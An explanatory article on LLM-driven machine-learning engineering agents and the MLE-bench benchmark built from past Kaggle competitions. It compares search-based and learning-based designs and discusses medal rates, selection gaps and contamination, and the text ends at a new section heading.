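# Search-based and learning-based agents for machine-learning engineering, and the limits of testing them on past competitions

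## Machine-learning engineering agents and the competitions used to test them

A machine-learning engineering agent uses a large language model (LLM) to do the work of a machine-learning engineer. It writes code to train a predictive model, runs it, checks the result and revises the code. Companies such as Google and Huawei, as well as several university groups, have published such agents. Some agents look up outside knowledge as they work, such as research papers or other people's solutions to similar problems. Others improve through their own experiments, most clearly when developers retrain the LLM on the outcomes. Researchers usually score both kinds on past competitions from Kaggle, a website where organisations post datasets and contestants compete to build the most accurate model.

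### From a dataset to a score

*Assembling Insights for Agentic Machine Learning Engineering Systems* (Jin, Li and colleagues, 2026) defines machine-learning engineering as the end-to-end work of turning a dataset and a modelling objective into a solution that runs. The engineer inspects the data, chooses a model, designs a way to check it, debugs, and decides how to use the computing time. Most programming comes with tests that the code passes or fails, but a predictive model has only a score on data it has never seen. The engineer can estimate that score only by running the training code, sometimes for hours.

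One example is a cut-down version of a real Kaggle task on New York taxi fares. The engineer receives a table of 10,000 rides with the pick-up time, the coordinates of both ends, the number of passengers and the fare, and must predict the missing fares in a second table of 1,000 rides. The metric is root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared difference between the predicted and actual fares. Lower is better, and because errors are squared, one error of ten dollars counts as much as a hundred errors of one dollar.

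A careful engineer would fit models on only 8,000 of the 10,000 rides, called the training data. The other 2,000 rides are the validation data. The engineer knows their fares but withholds them from the model, and uses the model's error on these rides, called the validation score, to choose between versions. The hidden-test data are the 1,000 rides whose fares only the organisers know, and the score on these rides, the hidden-test score, decides the result.

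An LLM agent goes through the same steps in a loop. It reads the task description and a few rows of the table, then writes a first script, perhaps a linear model on the raw coordinates, which gives a validation error of nine dollars (the figures are invented). Fares depend on distance, so the agent adds a column for the distance between the two points and runs the script again, and the error falls to five dollars. It then switches to gradient-boosted trees, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by the earlier ones. The script crashes on rows with missing coordinates. The agent reads the error message and fixes the code, and the validation error falls to four dollars. When time runs out, it applies its best script to the 1,000 unlabelled rides and submits a file of predictions.

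An agent's backbone is the language model that drives it. Its harness is the surrounding code, which supplies tools, memory and instructions and may also decide which version of the solution to work on next. AIDE, an early and influential harness, keeps a tree of candidate scripts and branches from the promising ones. Brilliantov, Hernández-Cano and Abbé (2026) point out in *How Much of a Harness Does a Strong Agent Need* that a backbone that can only return text needs a harness to run its code and pass back the errors. Many newer backbones can read files, run commands and debug within one long session, so their harness can be just a handful of tools.

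During all this work the agent sees only the validation score. *ScienceFlow* (2026), a report on an agent from Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab, puts the situation in a formula. If $A$ is the set of solutions the agent has saved, $V$ the validation signal and $U$ the final measure of success, the agent picks

$$\hat{s} = \arg\max_{s \in A} V(s)$$

and receives the grade $U(\hat{s})$. The two measures can come apart. After a hundred scripts, the one with the best validation score is partly the best and partly the luckiest on those particular 2,000 rides. Brilliantov and colleagues measured the cost on 14 Kaggle tasks. Their agent earned a medal in 55.7% of runs when it chose its own submission, and would have earned one in 60.4% had someone with access to the hidden labels chosen for it. The difference is the selection gap.

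The way an engineer selects validation data can also make the results misleading. Jin and colleagues describe a competition to predict whether Reddit comments break a given rule, in which the hidden test includes rules absent from the training data. A random split would test the model on rules it was trained on and would probably overestimate its performance. The solution they show holds out one whole rule at a time for validation.

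### Reinforcement learning in brief

In the taxi example the backbone itself never changes. Whatever the agent worked out about distances sits in its working text and disappears with the session, unless the harness saves it. Reinforcement learning changes the backbone. The policy is the model's rule for choosing what to do: given everything it has read so far, it assigns a probability to each possible next step. An action is one such step, here a script or an edit to a script. The reward is a number that grades the outcome, for example the improvement in validation score. After a batch of attempts, a training program adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers that fix its behaviour, so that actions with above-average reward become more probable and actions with below-average reward less so. In its simplest form the weight update is

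$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha\,(R - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights, $\pi_\theta$ for the policy, $s$ for what the model has read, $a$ for the action, $R$ for the reward, $b$ for the average reward and $\alpha$ for a small step size. A backbone trained this way on taxi rides should be more likely to compute the distance in its first script.

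### How MLE-bench turns old competitions into an exam

The standard test for these agents is OpenAI's *MLE-bench*. To build it, Chan, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) started with 5,673 finished Kaggle competitions, dropped the loosely vetted "community" ones, and screened the remaining 586 by hand. They kept a competition only if it was relevant to current machine learning and they could reproduce its grading and split its data sensibly. That left 75 competitions across 15 kinds of problem, from image segmentation to audio classification, and seven more for developers to practise on.

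Kaggle often keeps a competition's test set private even after the contest closes. In those cases the team built a new test set from the public training data, usually by holding out a tenth of it. The full taxi-fare competition was an exception. Holding out a tenth of its training table would have made a test set a hundred times larger than the original, so the team kept the original proportions. They also rewrote the grading code and checked that Kaggle's sample submission scored about the same on the old and new test sets. Because the new test sets come from public training data, many of the "hidden" labels belong to rows that anyone can download.

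In the standard setup, an agent has 24 hours per competition on a machine with 36 processor cores, 440 GB of memory and one Nvidia A10 GPU, a mid-range graphics processor with 24 GB of memory. Human contestants on Kaggle can often submit up to five times a day and see a score on a public leaderboard each time. The agent can use a local server to check the format of its submission, but it gets no score. The rules also forbid looking at solutions online.

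Chan and colleagues grade an agent by ranking its hidden-test score against the human scores on the competition's original leaderboard. They use Kaggle's private leaderboard because contestants sometimes overfit to the public one. The medal thresholds are Kaggle's own and depend on how many teams took part.

| Teams in the competition | Bronze | Silver | Gold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–99 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10% |
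| 100–249 | top 40% | top 20% | top 10 teams |
| 250–999 | top 100 teams | top 50 teams | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |
| 1,000 or more | top 10% | top 5% | top 10 teams, plus 0.2% of all teams |

In a competition with 2,000 teams, bronze medals go down to rank 200, silver to rank 100 and gold to rank 14. With 240 teams, bronze goes down to rank 96. The thresholds are meant to reflect a similar level of achievement regardless of the number of teams, but the bronze cutoff varies from the top 10% to the top 40%.

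The main measure is the any-medal rate, the share of competition runs in which the agent earns at least a bronze medal. This is a demanding target for a person. Chan and colleagues could find only nine people who had each won medals in 75 different Kaggle competitions. But the agents have newer methods and software than many of the original contestants had, and in slides for a 2025 conference Chan and colleagues warn that the agents' results are not directly comparable with those of humans.

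One pass over all 75 competitions takes up to 1,800 GPU-hours, so many teams run only MLE-bench Lite, the 22 competitions in the "low" complexity class. An experienced engineer could produce a sensible solution to any of these in under two hours, not counting the time to train models. Another 38 competitions are "medium" (two to ten hours) and 15 are "high" (more than ten). The Lite datasets total 158 GB, compared with 3.3 TB for the full set. Scores on Lite are generally higher and should not be compared with scores on the whole benchmark. The *ScienceFlow* agent, for example, won medals in 80.3% of its runs on the low class, 74.6% on the medium and 44.4% on the high.

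### Medal rates from 2024 to 2026

In October 2024, the best combination Chan and colleagues tried was AIDE with OpenAI's o1-preview as the backbone model, which earned a medal in 16.9% of runs. The medal rate depended on both the harness and the model. Three harnesses running GPT-4o earned medals in 0.8%, 4.4% and 8.7% of runs. With AIDE, the rate ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 405B to 16.9% for o1-preview.

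Jin and colleagues put the best system at over 60% by early 2026. They also note that the MLE-bench leaderboard has paused new submissions after complaints about the fairness of comparisons, so later figures come from the developers' own papers. *Pro² Agent* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google and Johns Hopkins University, has the most useful collection of these figures. The table below combines some of the results it lists with the 2024 starting point.

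| Date | Agent | Backbone | Hardware and time per task | Any-medal rate, all 75 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | AIDE | o1-preview | one A10, 24 h | 16.9% |
| June 2025 | ML-Master | DeepSeek-R1 | one A100, 12 h | 29.3% |
| September 2025 | R&D-Agent | GPT-5 | one V100, 12 h | 35.1% |
| December 2025 | ML-Master 2.0 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | two RTX 4090s, 24 h | 56.4% |
| February 2026 | MARS+ | Gemini 3 Pro Preview | two H100s, 24 h | 62.7% |
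| August 2026 | ScienceFlow | DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Preview | up to two GPUs, 24 h | 70.2% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | Gemini 3.5 Flash, supervised by Gemini 3.1 Pro | one A100, 24 h | 70.7% |
| November 2026 | Pro² Agent | as above | one A100, 48 h | 76.0% |

The overall rise is far too large to be noise, but the order of the agents near the top could be. One competition changes the any-medal rate by 1.3 percentage points, and *ScienceFlow*'s three runs earned 54, 53 and 51 medals. Pro² Agent earned 53 in its single 24-hour run, so the two agents are indistinguishable on this evidence. Pro² Agent's 48-hour run earned four more medals, only slightly more than the three-medal spread among *ScienceFlow*'s runs. The any-medal rate also counts bronze and gold equally, although MARS+ won gold in 33.8% of runs and Pro² Agent in only 25.3%, even with 48 hours.

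*From Experimental Artifacts to Solution Lineages* (Li, Murtadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a still higher figure, medals on 60 of the 75 tasks (80.0%), for an agent named Praxist. For each task, Li and colleagues count the attempt with the highest official score among those that passed their integrity checks, a choice an agent could not make without the hidden labels. Choosing the best attempt can raise the medal rate considerably, as in 2024, when o1-preview's rate doubled to 34.1% after Chan and colleagues counted the best of eight attempts. Li and colleagues decline to compare their result with the public leaderboard. They also ran Claude Code, Anthropic's general-purpose coding agent, with the Claude Opus 4.8 model, and it earned medals on 73.3% of the tasks without any harness designed for Kaggle.

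Hardware also differs from row to row, and it probably matters more than it once did. In 2024, AIDE with GPT-4o did about equally well with no GPU (9.1%), one (8.7%) and two (10.2%), and Chan and colleagues saw no attempt to use the second GPU in the logs they read. *ScienceFlow* estimates that its agent's score would fall from 70.2% to 63.6% if each task had at most one GPU.

Brilliantov and colleagues ran four published harnesses and a plain coding agent on 30 MLE-bench tasks, using the same backbone models, hardware and 24-hour limit, to separate the backbone's contribution from the harness's. None of the four harnesses beat the plain agent with frontier backbones. This suggests that much of the rise since 2024 came from better language models and less from the harnesses, although the experiment covers only current systems and cannot show how much each contributed to gains in earlier years.

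Testing on past competitions also makes the scores harder to interpret. The language model behind an agent learns from public text, and Chan and colleagues acknowledge that this text may include Kaggle's competition pages, winning solutions and even the data behind the test sets. Other agents retrieve solutions while they work, or train on their own earlier attempts. A medal counts the same whether the agent adapted a winner's write-up or found its solution by experiment. What does a medal rate of 70% tell us about how an agent would do on a dataset that nobody has worked on before, and does the answer depend on how the agent gets its knowledge?

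## What "search-based" and "learning-based" mean

An LLM agent can improve on its underlying model's first attempt in four ways, which differ in where the new information comes from and where the agent keeps it.

| Source of improvement | Where the information comes from | Where the agent keeps it | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside knowledge | Papers, web pages, other people's solutions | The context, meaning the text the backbone reads | One run |
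| Solution search | The agent's experiments on the current task | The scripts, scores and notes of the run | One run |
| Written memory | The agent's runs on earlier tasks | A file or database | From task to task |
| Updated weights | Rewards from training tasks | The backbone itself | As long as the retrained model is in use |

In the taxi-fare task, an agent might read a forum post that recommends adding a column for the distance to the airport. It might find the same column after trying twenty others. It might get the idea from a note it kept on an earlier bicycle-hire task, where the distance to the nearest station mattered. Or developers might have trained its backbone on so many similar tasks that it includes the column in its first script. The final script and its score could be identical in all four cases.

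The notation of reinforcement learning makes the difference explicit. The text $s$ on which the policy $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ bases its choice of action can include the task description $x$, outside knowledge $k$, the history $h$ of the current run and notes $m$ from earlier tasks, so the agent draws its next action from

$$a \sim \pi_\theta(\,\cdot \mid x, k, h, m)$$

Looking things up changes $k$, solution search changes $h$, written memory changes $m$, and training changes $\theta$, the backbone's weights. Jin and colleagues point out that outside knowledge and notes from earlier tasks both reach the agent as text, and that designs differ in when that text arrives. Some harnesses put all of it into the opening context, while others give the agent a list of short descriptions and let it open the full text of those it needs.

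To judge how search-based or learning-based an agent is, it helps to ask what it would lose without the web and everything copied from it, and what it would lose without its own history. Neither loss would affect what its backbone model learned from public text in its original training, so even an agent that looks nothing up starts with a good deal of other people's knowledge.

### Two meanings of "search"

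Several works use "search" for what AIDE does. One of them, *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), which concerns a spacecraft-trajectory competition, calls AIDE "search-based" because it explores a tree of candidate programs. The word "search" is also in the full title of MLE-STAR, an agent that begins with models it finds on the web, but there it means looking things up. AIDE's kind of search needs no internet connection except to call the LLM. A clearer name for it is "solution search", which leaves "search-based" for agents that retrieve knowledge from outside the task.

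An agent can also look things up without a live internet connection. Jin and colleagues distinguish agents that search the web during a task from agents such as DS-Agent and MLEvolve, which rely on a knowledge base their developers built beforehand from sources such as public code and competition solutions. Disconnecting DS-Agent from the internet would change little, so a test of how much it relies on other people's work would have to empty its knowledge base.

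### How AIDE finds a better script

*AIDE* (Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues, 2025) treats machine-learning engineering as the optimisation problem of finding the script with the best validation score. Nobody can run every possible script, so AIDE builds a tree in which each node is a script with its score and each branch is an attempt to improve on the script it starts from. At every step, the harness picks one script and gives it to the LLM with a short summary of the tree so far. The LLM writes a new version, and the harness runs it and adds it to the tree with its score.

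The harness follows a fixed rule to select the next step. If the tree has fewer first drafts than the developers specified, the LLM writes another from scratch. Otherwise, if a script has crashed and repair attempts remain, the LLM gets the error message and tries to fix the script. If neither applies, the LLM improves the best working script, usually by making a single change, such as a different optimiser, so that any difference in the score comes from that change.

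Suppose the developers ask for three drafts in the taxi-fare task (the scores are again invented). The first is a linear model with an error of nine dollars, the second uses boosted trees and crashes, and the third is a small neural network with an error of seven dollars. AIDE then fixes how the boosted-tree script handles missing coordinates, and the script runs with an error of six dollars. This is the best script so far, so AIDE adds a distance column to it, and the error falls to four dollars. The next change makes the error worse, so AIDE doesn't build on that version and tries a different change to the script with the four-dollar error.

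The summary lists scores, settings and debugging hints but omits the full logs, so that the LLM has less text to read. The LLM also gets a brief preview of the data, with details such as the number of rows and the column names. In February 2024, Jiang and colleagues submitted a solution that AIDE had produced using GPT-4 Turbo to the real taxi-fare competition. It ranked 819th out of 1,485 teams.

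Using a tree also makes a large difference on harder tests. On MLE-bench Lite, o1-preview earned medals in 7.6% of runs without AIDE and 36.4% with it. The share of valid submissions rose from 63.6% to 92.4%, so part of the gain probably came from getting broken scripts to run. Another part may come simply from picking the best of many scripts. A harness that generated a hundred unrelated drafts and submitted the best one would also do better with more time, even though no draft would build on earlier ones. AIDE does use information from earlier drafts, through the summary and the script it chooses to revise, but we can't tell from this comparison how much of the gain that explains.

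Improvement within a run can also stall. The evaluation organisation METR tested AIDE with o1-preview on RE-Bench, a set of seven AI research tasks that human experts had also attempted. Jiang and colleagues report that AIDE was ahead of the experts within six hours because it could run experiments faster, but the experts eventually caught up. They attribute this to AIDE's rule of always improving the best script, which can leave it stuck with an approach that has little room to improve. In one task, AIDE tended to repeat small patches when it needed a new strategy.

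AIDE improves during a run but not from one task to the next, so the common complaint that prompted agents do not improve with experience is true of it only across tasks. When AIDE finishes the taxi task and starts another, its tree is empty and its backbone has the same weights as before, so it begins its hundredth competition just as it began its first. Erasing its history would therefore matter only in the middle of a task, when it would send AIDE back to a first draft. Removing web access would not affect AIDE, since it has no step for looking things up.

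### Prompted and trained agents

*ML-Agent* (Liu, Chai and colleagues, 2025) calls an agent prompt-based if its behaviour comes from instructions to a fixed model, and learning-based if training on the agent's own experiments changes the model's weights. The paper's own agent is learning-based and uses a 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, trained by reinforcement learning on nine machine-learning tasks. Erasing what it learned from them would require restoring the weights from before the training.

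This division is easy to confuse with the one between looking things up and learning from experiments. Whether an agent consults outside sources is separate from whether developers train its backbone, and any combination is possible. Liu and colleagues count both AIDE, which retrieves nothing, and MLCopilot, which retrieves past experience to guide its decisions, as prompt-based. MLE-STAR also belongs in that group, because it looks things up but its backbone is fixed. Developers could also give a trained agent a web browser.

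Liu and colleagues accept that prompted agents may draw on past experience, but argue that the agents' strategies remain static because the underlying model never trains on it. The weights do stay fixed, but behaviour can still change, since the same model can write a very different script once its context contains a useful note. Liu and colleagues are more persuasive when they argue that prompted agents tend to need large, expensive models, and they want to give a small model the same skills through training. Notes also take up room in the context, and the model has to process them again in every session. A trained model can work without the notes, but developers cannot delete one bad lesson from its weights as they could delete a written note.

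### Lessons from earlier tasks in ML-Master 2.0

Several of the researchers behind ML-Agent also worked on ML-Master 2.0, an agent that carries experience from one task to the next without any training. *Toward Ultra-Long-Horizon Agentic Science* (Zhu, Cai and colleagues, 2026) describes its three-layer memory. The first layer holds the raw material of the current round of experiments, such as code, plans and error messages. When the round ends, an LLM condenses its logs into a short summary for the second layer, such as a note that a certain feature was harmful, and the harness drops the logs. When a task ends, an LLM records in the third layer lessons that may help on other tasks, such as a reliable way to prepare images.

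On a new task, the harness looks for lessons from similar tasks. It turns the description $d$ of the new task into an embedding $E(d)$, a list of numbers that places texts with similar meanings close together. It then retrieves the lesson from each earlier task $n$ whose description $d_n$ satisfies

$$\cos\big(E(d_n), E(d)\big) > \delta$$

where the cosine measures how closely the two embeddings point in the same direction and $\delta$ is a threshold. To fill the third layer before the test, Zhu and colleagues used 407 Kaggle competitions, leaving out those in MLE-bench.

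A competition on apple leaf diseases shows the layers working together. The agent started from a retrieved lesson that recommended a Vision Transformer, a common kind of image model, with small input images. It then tried a larger model of another kind, ConvNeXt, at a higher resolution. In its summary of that round, the agent identified the change of model and resolution as the decisive factor.

Zhu and colleagues measured what each layer contributes by removing it and running the agent once on the 22 competitions of MLE-bench Lite.

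| Version of ML-Master 2.0 | Competitions with a medal | Any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full memory | 16 of 22 | 72.7% |
| Without lessons from earlier tasks | 12 of 22 | 54.5% |
| Without summaries of earlier rounds | 13 of 22 | 59.1% |
| Without revising code in response to results | 5 of 22 | 22.7% |

The agent won four more medals with the lessons from earlier tasks than without them. One run per version is weak evidence, but the full agent's results varied little in the main experiment, where three runs on the same competitions averaged 75.8% with a standard error of 1.5 points. The four-medal gap is therefore unlikely to be luck alone, although its true size is uncertain. Experiments within the task mattered far more. Without them, the agent won only five medals, even though it kept its lessons from hundreds of earlier competitions.

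ML-Master 2.0 uses the same machinery as an agent that looks up other people's solutions, since it compares descriptions and copies the matching text into the context. But Jin and colleagues class its lessons as the product of its own runs, and Zhu and colleagues describe no step that consults the web. Without the web it would lose little, and without its history it would lose a great deal. It learns across tasks in the loose sense that earlier tasks change what it does later, while its backbone stays the same. (If such a memory keeps growing during a benchmark, the order of the test tasks also begins to matter.)

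### Agent K and the Grandmaster claim

In November 2024, Grosnit, Maraval and colleagues at Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab and University College London presented Agent K in *Large Language Models Orchestrating Structured Reasoning Achieve Kaggle Grandmaster Level*. Agent K runs on the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, and they claim it learns from experience through written memory, without any change to the model's weights. They chose memory over training because training needs many examples, and a large data-science task can take days or weeks to produce one.

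Agent K stores code that has passed a set of automatic checks and retrieves it for later tasks. It also records which tasks it has completed and which it has failed, and uses these records to choose the next one. It gives priority to tasks that resemble its successes and are not much harder, so it progresses gradually from simple problems to more difficult ones. Grosnit and colleagues describe this process in terms of reinforcement learning, with states, actions and rewards, but the rewards only change the contents of a database and leave the model unchanged.

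Grosnit and colleagues tested Agent K on 65 Kaggle competitions and counted the equivalent of six gold, three silver and seven bronze medals. They took five gold medals as the requirement for Grandmaster, Kaggle's highest rank, and so announced that Agent K had reached that level.

The medals do not support such a high title. Two of the golds came from Kaggle's "playground" series, which is meant for practice. Another came from a contest with 37 teams whose name, "sbu-ai-finalproject", suggests a university course, and a fourth came from a contest with 41 teams. Grosnit and colleagues explain in a footnote that they added the word "level" because the results cover community and playground competitions as well as Kaggle's featured ones. They applied Kaggle's medal formula even where Kaggle awards no medals. Chan and colleagues do the same in MLE-bench, but they left out community competitions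 and do not turn the medals into a Kaggle rank. Agent K could also submit to Kaggle, see its public score and use that score to choose its final submission, which MLE-bench does not allow.

A direct comparison with people is less impressive. Grosnit and colleagues rated Agent K against 5,856 contestants who had entered at least three of the same competitions, and it came in the top 38%. They describe this as comparable to Expert, two ranks below Grandmaster, but also report that its rating falls within the middle half of the ratings of Grandmasters in the group. If a place in the top 38% is enough to match or beat at least a quarter of the Grandmasters, the rating cannot be very good at distinguishing Grandmasters from ordinary contestants in these competitions.

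The evidence that experience helped Agent K is also narrower than the headline claim. Grosnit and colleagues tested the memory on setting up tasks, which means turning a Kaggle page and its raw files into data that a model can train on. For the same amount of generated text, Agent K set up more tasks when it used its memory to choose the next one than when it chose at random. The backbone model was fixed, so this improvement came from experience, but it was in preparing tasks, not in the quality of the final predictions. Erasing the history would probably make Agent K slower to set up new tasks, but the effect on its medal count is unknown. Agent K has no library of winning solutions, but without web access it would lose Kaggle's feedback and the public image and text models it builds on.

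### Agents that combine several sources

Other agents would suffer from both removals. *CoMind* (2025) presents an agent that draws on the Kaggle community's shared knowledge and refines several solutions in parallel. Without the community's material, it could still improve its own drafts but would start with fewer ideas. It would keep those ideas if it lost the history of its run, but it would have no record of which ones worked. Its developers tested it on MLE-bench and on eight competitions that were still in progress. No winner of those eight had yet written up a solution, so the agent could borrow only what people knew before the contests ended.

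According to Jin and colleagues, AIBuildAI-2 has a knowledge base drawn from outside sources and adds lessons from its own completed runs. This makes the two removals hard to separate. Suppose an agent reads about a trick in a winner's write-up, tests it on the taxi data and saves a note that it worked. The note combines someone else's trick with the agent's own test result, and deleting the write-up would leave it in place. If developers later trained the backbone on that run, the trick could remain in the weights even after someone deleted the note.

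"Search-based" and "learning-based" describe the two ends of a range. A purely search-based agent looks up a method and writes a single script, so all its new information comes from other people. A purely learning-based agent looks nothing up, and its backbone has changed through its own experiments. AIDE and ML-Master 2.0 rely on their own experiments but keep the results outside the weights, while CoMind and AIBuildAI-2 combine their own results with other people's. A single system could use all four sources, and its medal rate alone would not show which of them led to the medals.

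## Agents that retrieve public solutions and papers

An agent that looks nothing up relies on what its language model learned in training, and language models tend to suggest methods that were common in their training text. *MLE-STAR* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) reports that models proposed logistic regression even for a Kaggle competition on toxic comments. Logistic regression is a simple linear method that, for text, usually works from word counts, so it misses most of what depends on word order. Similarly, AIDE mostly chose ResNet, a neural network from 2015, for image tasks, although stronger image models had been public for years.

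Through retrieval, an agent can find a better method and learn how to use it. The method's name alone is often not enough, because the agent's backbone LLM may be unable to write a working script for a model that rarely appeared in its training data.

### DS-Agent's case bank

DS-Agent (Guo, Deng and colleagues, February 2024) was an early attempt to supply this knowledge. It uses case-based reasoning, a decades-old technique in which a program solves a new problem by adapting the solution to a similar old one. The researchers collected the winning teams' reports and the top-ranked public code from several recently finished Kaggle competitions, then used GPT-3.5 to turn the code into short written descriptions.

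The agent compares embeddings to find the cases most similar to a new task. An LLM ranks these by how useful they look, and the agent adapts the top case into a plan, writes a script and runs it. The LLM uses the results in the next ranking, so the agent can change cases between rounds. On the taxi-fare task, it might begin with a case about house prices and switch to one about delivery times after its first results show that distance matters. In the earlier notation, the agent chooses new outside knowledge $k$ in each round based on its history $h$.

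If a script improves on earlier ones, the agent adds it to the bank. Guo and colleagues used the test set to check for improvement, which an agent in a real competition could not do.

They tested how much the cases helped on 12 tasks with GPT-4. They ranked the runs on each task and averaged the rank of each version's best run, so a perfect score would be 1. The full agent averaged 2.08. A version that always used the most similar case, regardless of the results, averaged 2.58, and a version with no cases averaged 3.41. Both the cases and the freedom to switch between them seem to have helped.

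On 18 further tasks, DS-Agent had to write a working script in one attempt, with one stored script as an example. With GPT-4 it succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 60% for the best alternative, and a run cost about 13 cents instead of $1.60. But DS-Agent had written the stored scripts itself on the first 12 tasks, so this result partly reflects the use of written memory. The scripts also helped more than the winners' advice did, and performance fell quickly when Guo and colleagues put more than one example in the context.

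DS-Agent's main weakness is that its case bank covers only text, time series and tables, the same three kinds of data as the 30 test tasks. Nam and colleagues found no cases for image classification or audio in its public code, and someone would have to collect them before the agent could attempt much of MLE-bench on equal terms. Adding cases takes far fewer resources than retraining a model, which Guo and colleagues present as a strength, but a person still has to know which cases will be needed.

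### MLE-STAR step by step

Nam and colleagues at Google Cloud and the Korean university KAIST replaced the hand-built bank with Google Search. Their agent, MLE-STAR, first passes on the task description and asks for four recent, effective models that could win the competition, each with short example code. This request does not exclude pages about the competition itself, although Nam and colleagues did check the final scripts for copying.

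The agent writes one simple script for each model and computes each script's validation score. To save time, it trains on at most 30,000 rows at this stage and uses the full data for the final submission. It then takes the best script and tries to add the second-best model, averaging the two models' predictions. If the validation score is at least as good as before, the agent keeps the combination and tries to add the next model. Otherwise it stops merging.

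Everything after this point comes from the agent's own experiments. AIDE gives its LLM a whole script to improve, and Nam and colleagues argue that this makes agents jump between parts before exploring any of them properly. MLE-STAR first runs an ablation, an experiment that removes parts one at a time to see how much each matters. In one example, the agent's script reached a validation accuracy of 82.0% on Spaceship Titanic, a practice competition to predict which passengers of a fictional spaceship vanished into another dimension. Accuracy fell to 78.9% without the step that turns categories into columns of zeros and ones, and to 81.0% without the step that rescales the numbers. Removing the step that fills in missing values didn't change it.

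The agent would therefore work on the categories first. (The second result is a little odd, because the script used boosted trees, which should hardly be affected by rescaling. A drop of one percentage point may be mostly noise.) An LLM proposes a plan for that block of code, such as combining a passenger's deck and side of the ship into one feature, and the agent rewrites only that block. It tries four plans, and each new plan takes account of the scores of the earlier ones. If $s_t$ is the current script, $s_t^0,\dots,s_t^3$ are the four rewritten versions and $h$ is the validation score, the next script is

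$$s_{t+1} = \arg\max_{s \,\in\, \{s_t,\, s_t^0,\, \dots,\, s_t^3\}} h(s)$$

The agent then runs a new ablation, picks another block and repeats the process, for four rounds in all.

MLE-STAR produces two such solutions in parallel and spends five more rounds looking for a good way to combine them. It might start with a plain average of their predictions, then try a weighted average, then train a small model to set how much weight each solution gets. A full run took 14.1 hours on average, slightly less than AIDE's 15.4.

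### How much of the gain comes from the web

On MLE-bench Lite, with both agents using Gemini 2.0 Flash, MLE-STAR earned medals in 43.9% of runs and AIDE in 25.8%. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MLE-STAR reached 63.6%. Nam and colleagues also describe their improvement over the best baseline as a rise from 25.8% to 63.6%, but those two figures come from different models as well as different agents.

Even the comparison with a shared backbone does not isolate the effect of web search, because MLE-STAR differs from AIDE in many other ways. It merges models, refines one code block at a time and combines its final solutions. It also checks for provided data that the script has ignored and corrects faulty validation. Of these features, Nam and colleagues tested only the final combination separately on the whole of Lite. The table converts their percentages into counts of runs, with three runs on each of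 the 22 competitions.

| Agent, with Gemini 2.0 Flash | Runs with a medal, out of 66 | Any-medal rate |
|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 17 | 25.8% |
| MLE-STAR, no combination of final solutions | 25 | 37.9% |
| MLE-STAR, solution with the best validation score | 28 | 42.4% |
| MLE-STAR, plain average of solutions | 29 | 43.9% |
| MLE-STAR, combination strategy chosen by the agent | 29 | 43.9% |

Combining solutions accounts for about four of the twelve extra medals, and a plain average did as well as the more elaborate search for a way to combine them. The other eight could come from retrieval, refinement or a higher rate of valid submissions, which was 95.5% for MLE-STAR and 78.8% for AIDE. The standard errors are about six percentage points, so this breakdown of the medals is imprecise.

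Nam and colleagues have some indirect evidence that retrieval helps. On image classification, MLE-STAR mostly used models newer than ResNet, such as EfficientNet and the Vision Transformer, and won medals in 37% of cases, compared with 26% for AIDE. The newer models probably helped, but MLE-STAR also applied its refinement steps to those tasks. Nam and colleagues do not report a direct test, in which the backbone would suggest four models with example code, without retrieval, and the rest of MLE-STAR would stay the same.

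Four of MLE-STAR's six developers later worked on MARS, an agent that learns from its own experiments. It compares each new solution with the best one so far, works out which change made the difference and records this for later attempts (Chen, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues, 2026). With Gemini 2.5 Pro, MARS earned medals in 68.2% of its runs on Lite, compared with 36.4% for AIDE on the same hardware. *MLEvolve* (Du, Yan and colleagues, 2026) lists the same 68.2% for a later version of MLE-STAR with the same model. The two teams may have used different hardware, but it seems that an agent can reach this level without MLE-STAR's kind of web search.

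### AutoMind's library of posts and papers

AutoMind (Luo, Ou and colleagues, 2025) is a better test of retrieval because its developers ran the agent with and without its library. For the library, they collected 3,237 forum posts about solutions to 455 Kaggle competitions. They added papers from the previous three years of leading conferences such as NeurIPS and ICML, and from specialist journals such as *Bioinformatics*. The agent can take small tricks that winners found useful from the posts and whole methods from the papers.

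Tasks with similar descriptions can need different techniques, so Luo and colleagues did not want to rely only on the similarity of descriptions. An LLM labels each post and the new task by type of problem, first broadly (computer vision) and then more narrowly (image classification), and chooses each label by a vote over five attempts. The agent then looks for similar posts under the new task's labels, discards any about the target competition and ranks the rest. Luo and colleagues report that 84% of the posts retrieved this way were relevant, compared with 52% for embeddings alone. By their own counts, however, the difference was much smaller, with 56 relevant results out of 75 for their method and 51 for embeddings.

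AutoMind builds a tree of scripts much as AIDE does, but sometimes improves a script other than the best one to avoid getting stuck. It consults papers when drafting a new solution and tricks when improving a working one.

Luo and colleagues tested it on 15 MLE-bench tasks, after excluding those on which the previous best agent had made no valid submission. They measured the win rate, the share of human contestants whose scores the agent beats. With DeepSeek-V3 as the backbone, the average win rate was 41% with the library and 33% without it. The library added 11 percentage points on the tasks they class as easy and 12 on the medium ones, but only 2 on the hard ones, which include the taxi-fare competition. With just four to six tasks in each group, this pattern could easily be due to chance.

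On average, AutoMind outperformed AIDE only when it had its library. Without the library, it scored slightly below the 36% that AIDE reached with the same backbone. Luo and colleagues say that AutoMind without the library still outperformed AIDE, but this is true only when counting the best of three runs on each task (52% against 48%).

The most striking difference came on a 2024 competition called BELKA, which asks which small molecules bind to certain proteins. AutoMind scored 0.39 with the library and 0.19 without it, on a scale where 1 is perfect, and AIDE scored 0.33. In the run that Luo and colleagues describe, AutoMind retrieved two papers on how drugs interact with proteins, MolTrans and DeepDTA, and used their ideas to design a network that takes the structures of both the molecule and the protein as input. Without the library, it fed summary statistics about the molecules into a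 small general-purpose network. AIDE used boosted trees. Retrieval should help most in cases like this, where the task is specialised and the obvious general method is weak. But this result comes from one competition, with three runs per agent.

### CoMind and the simulated Kaggle community

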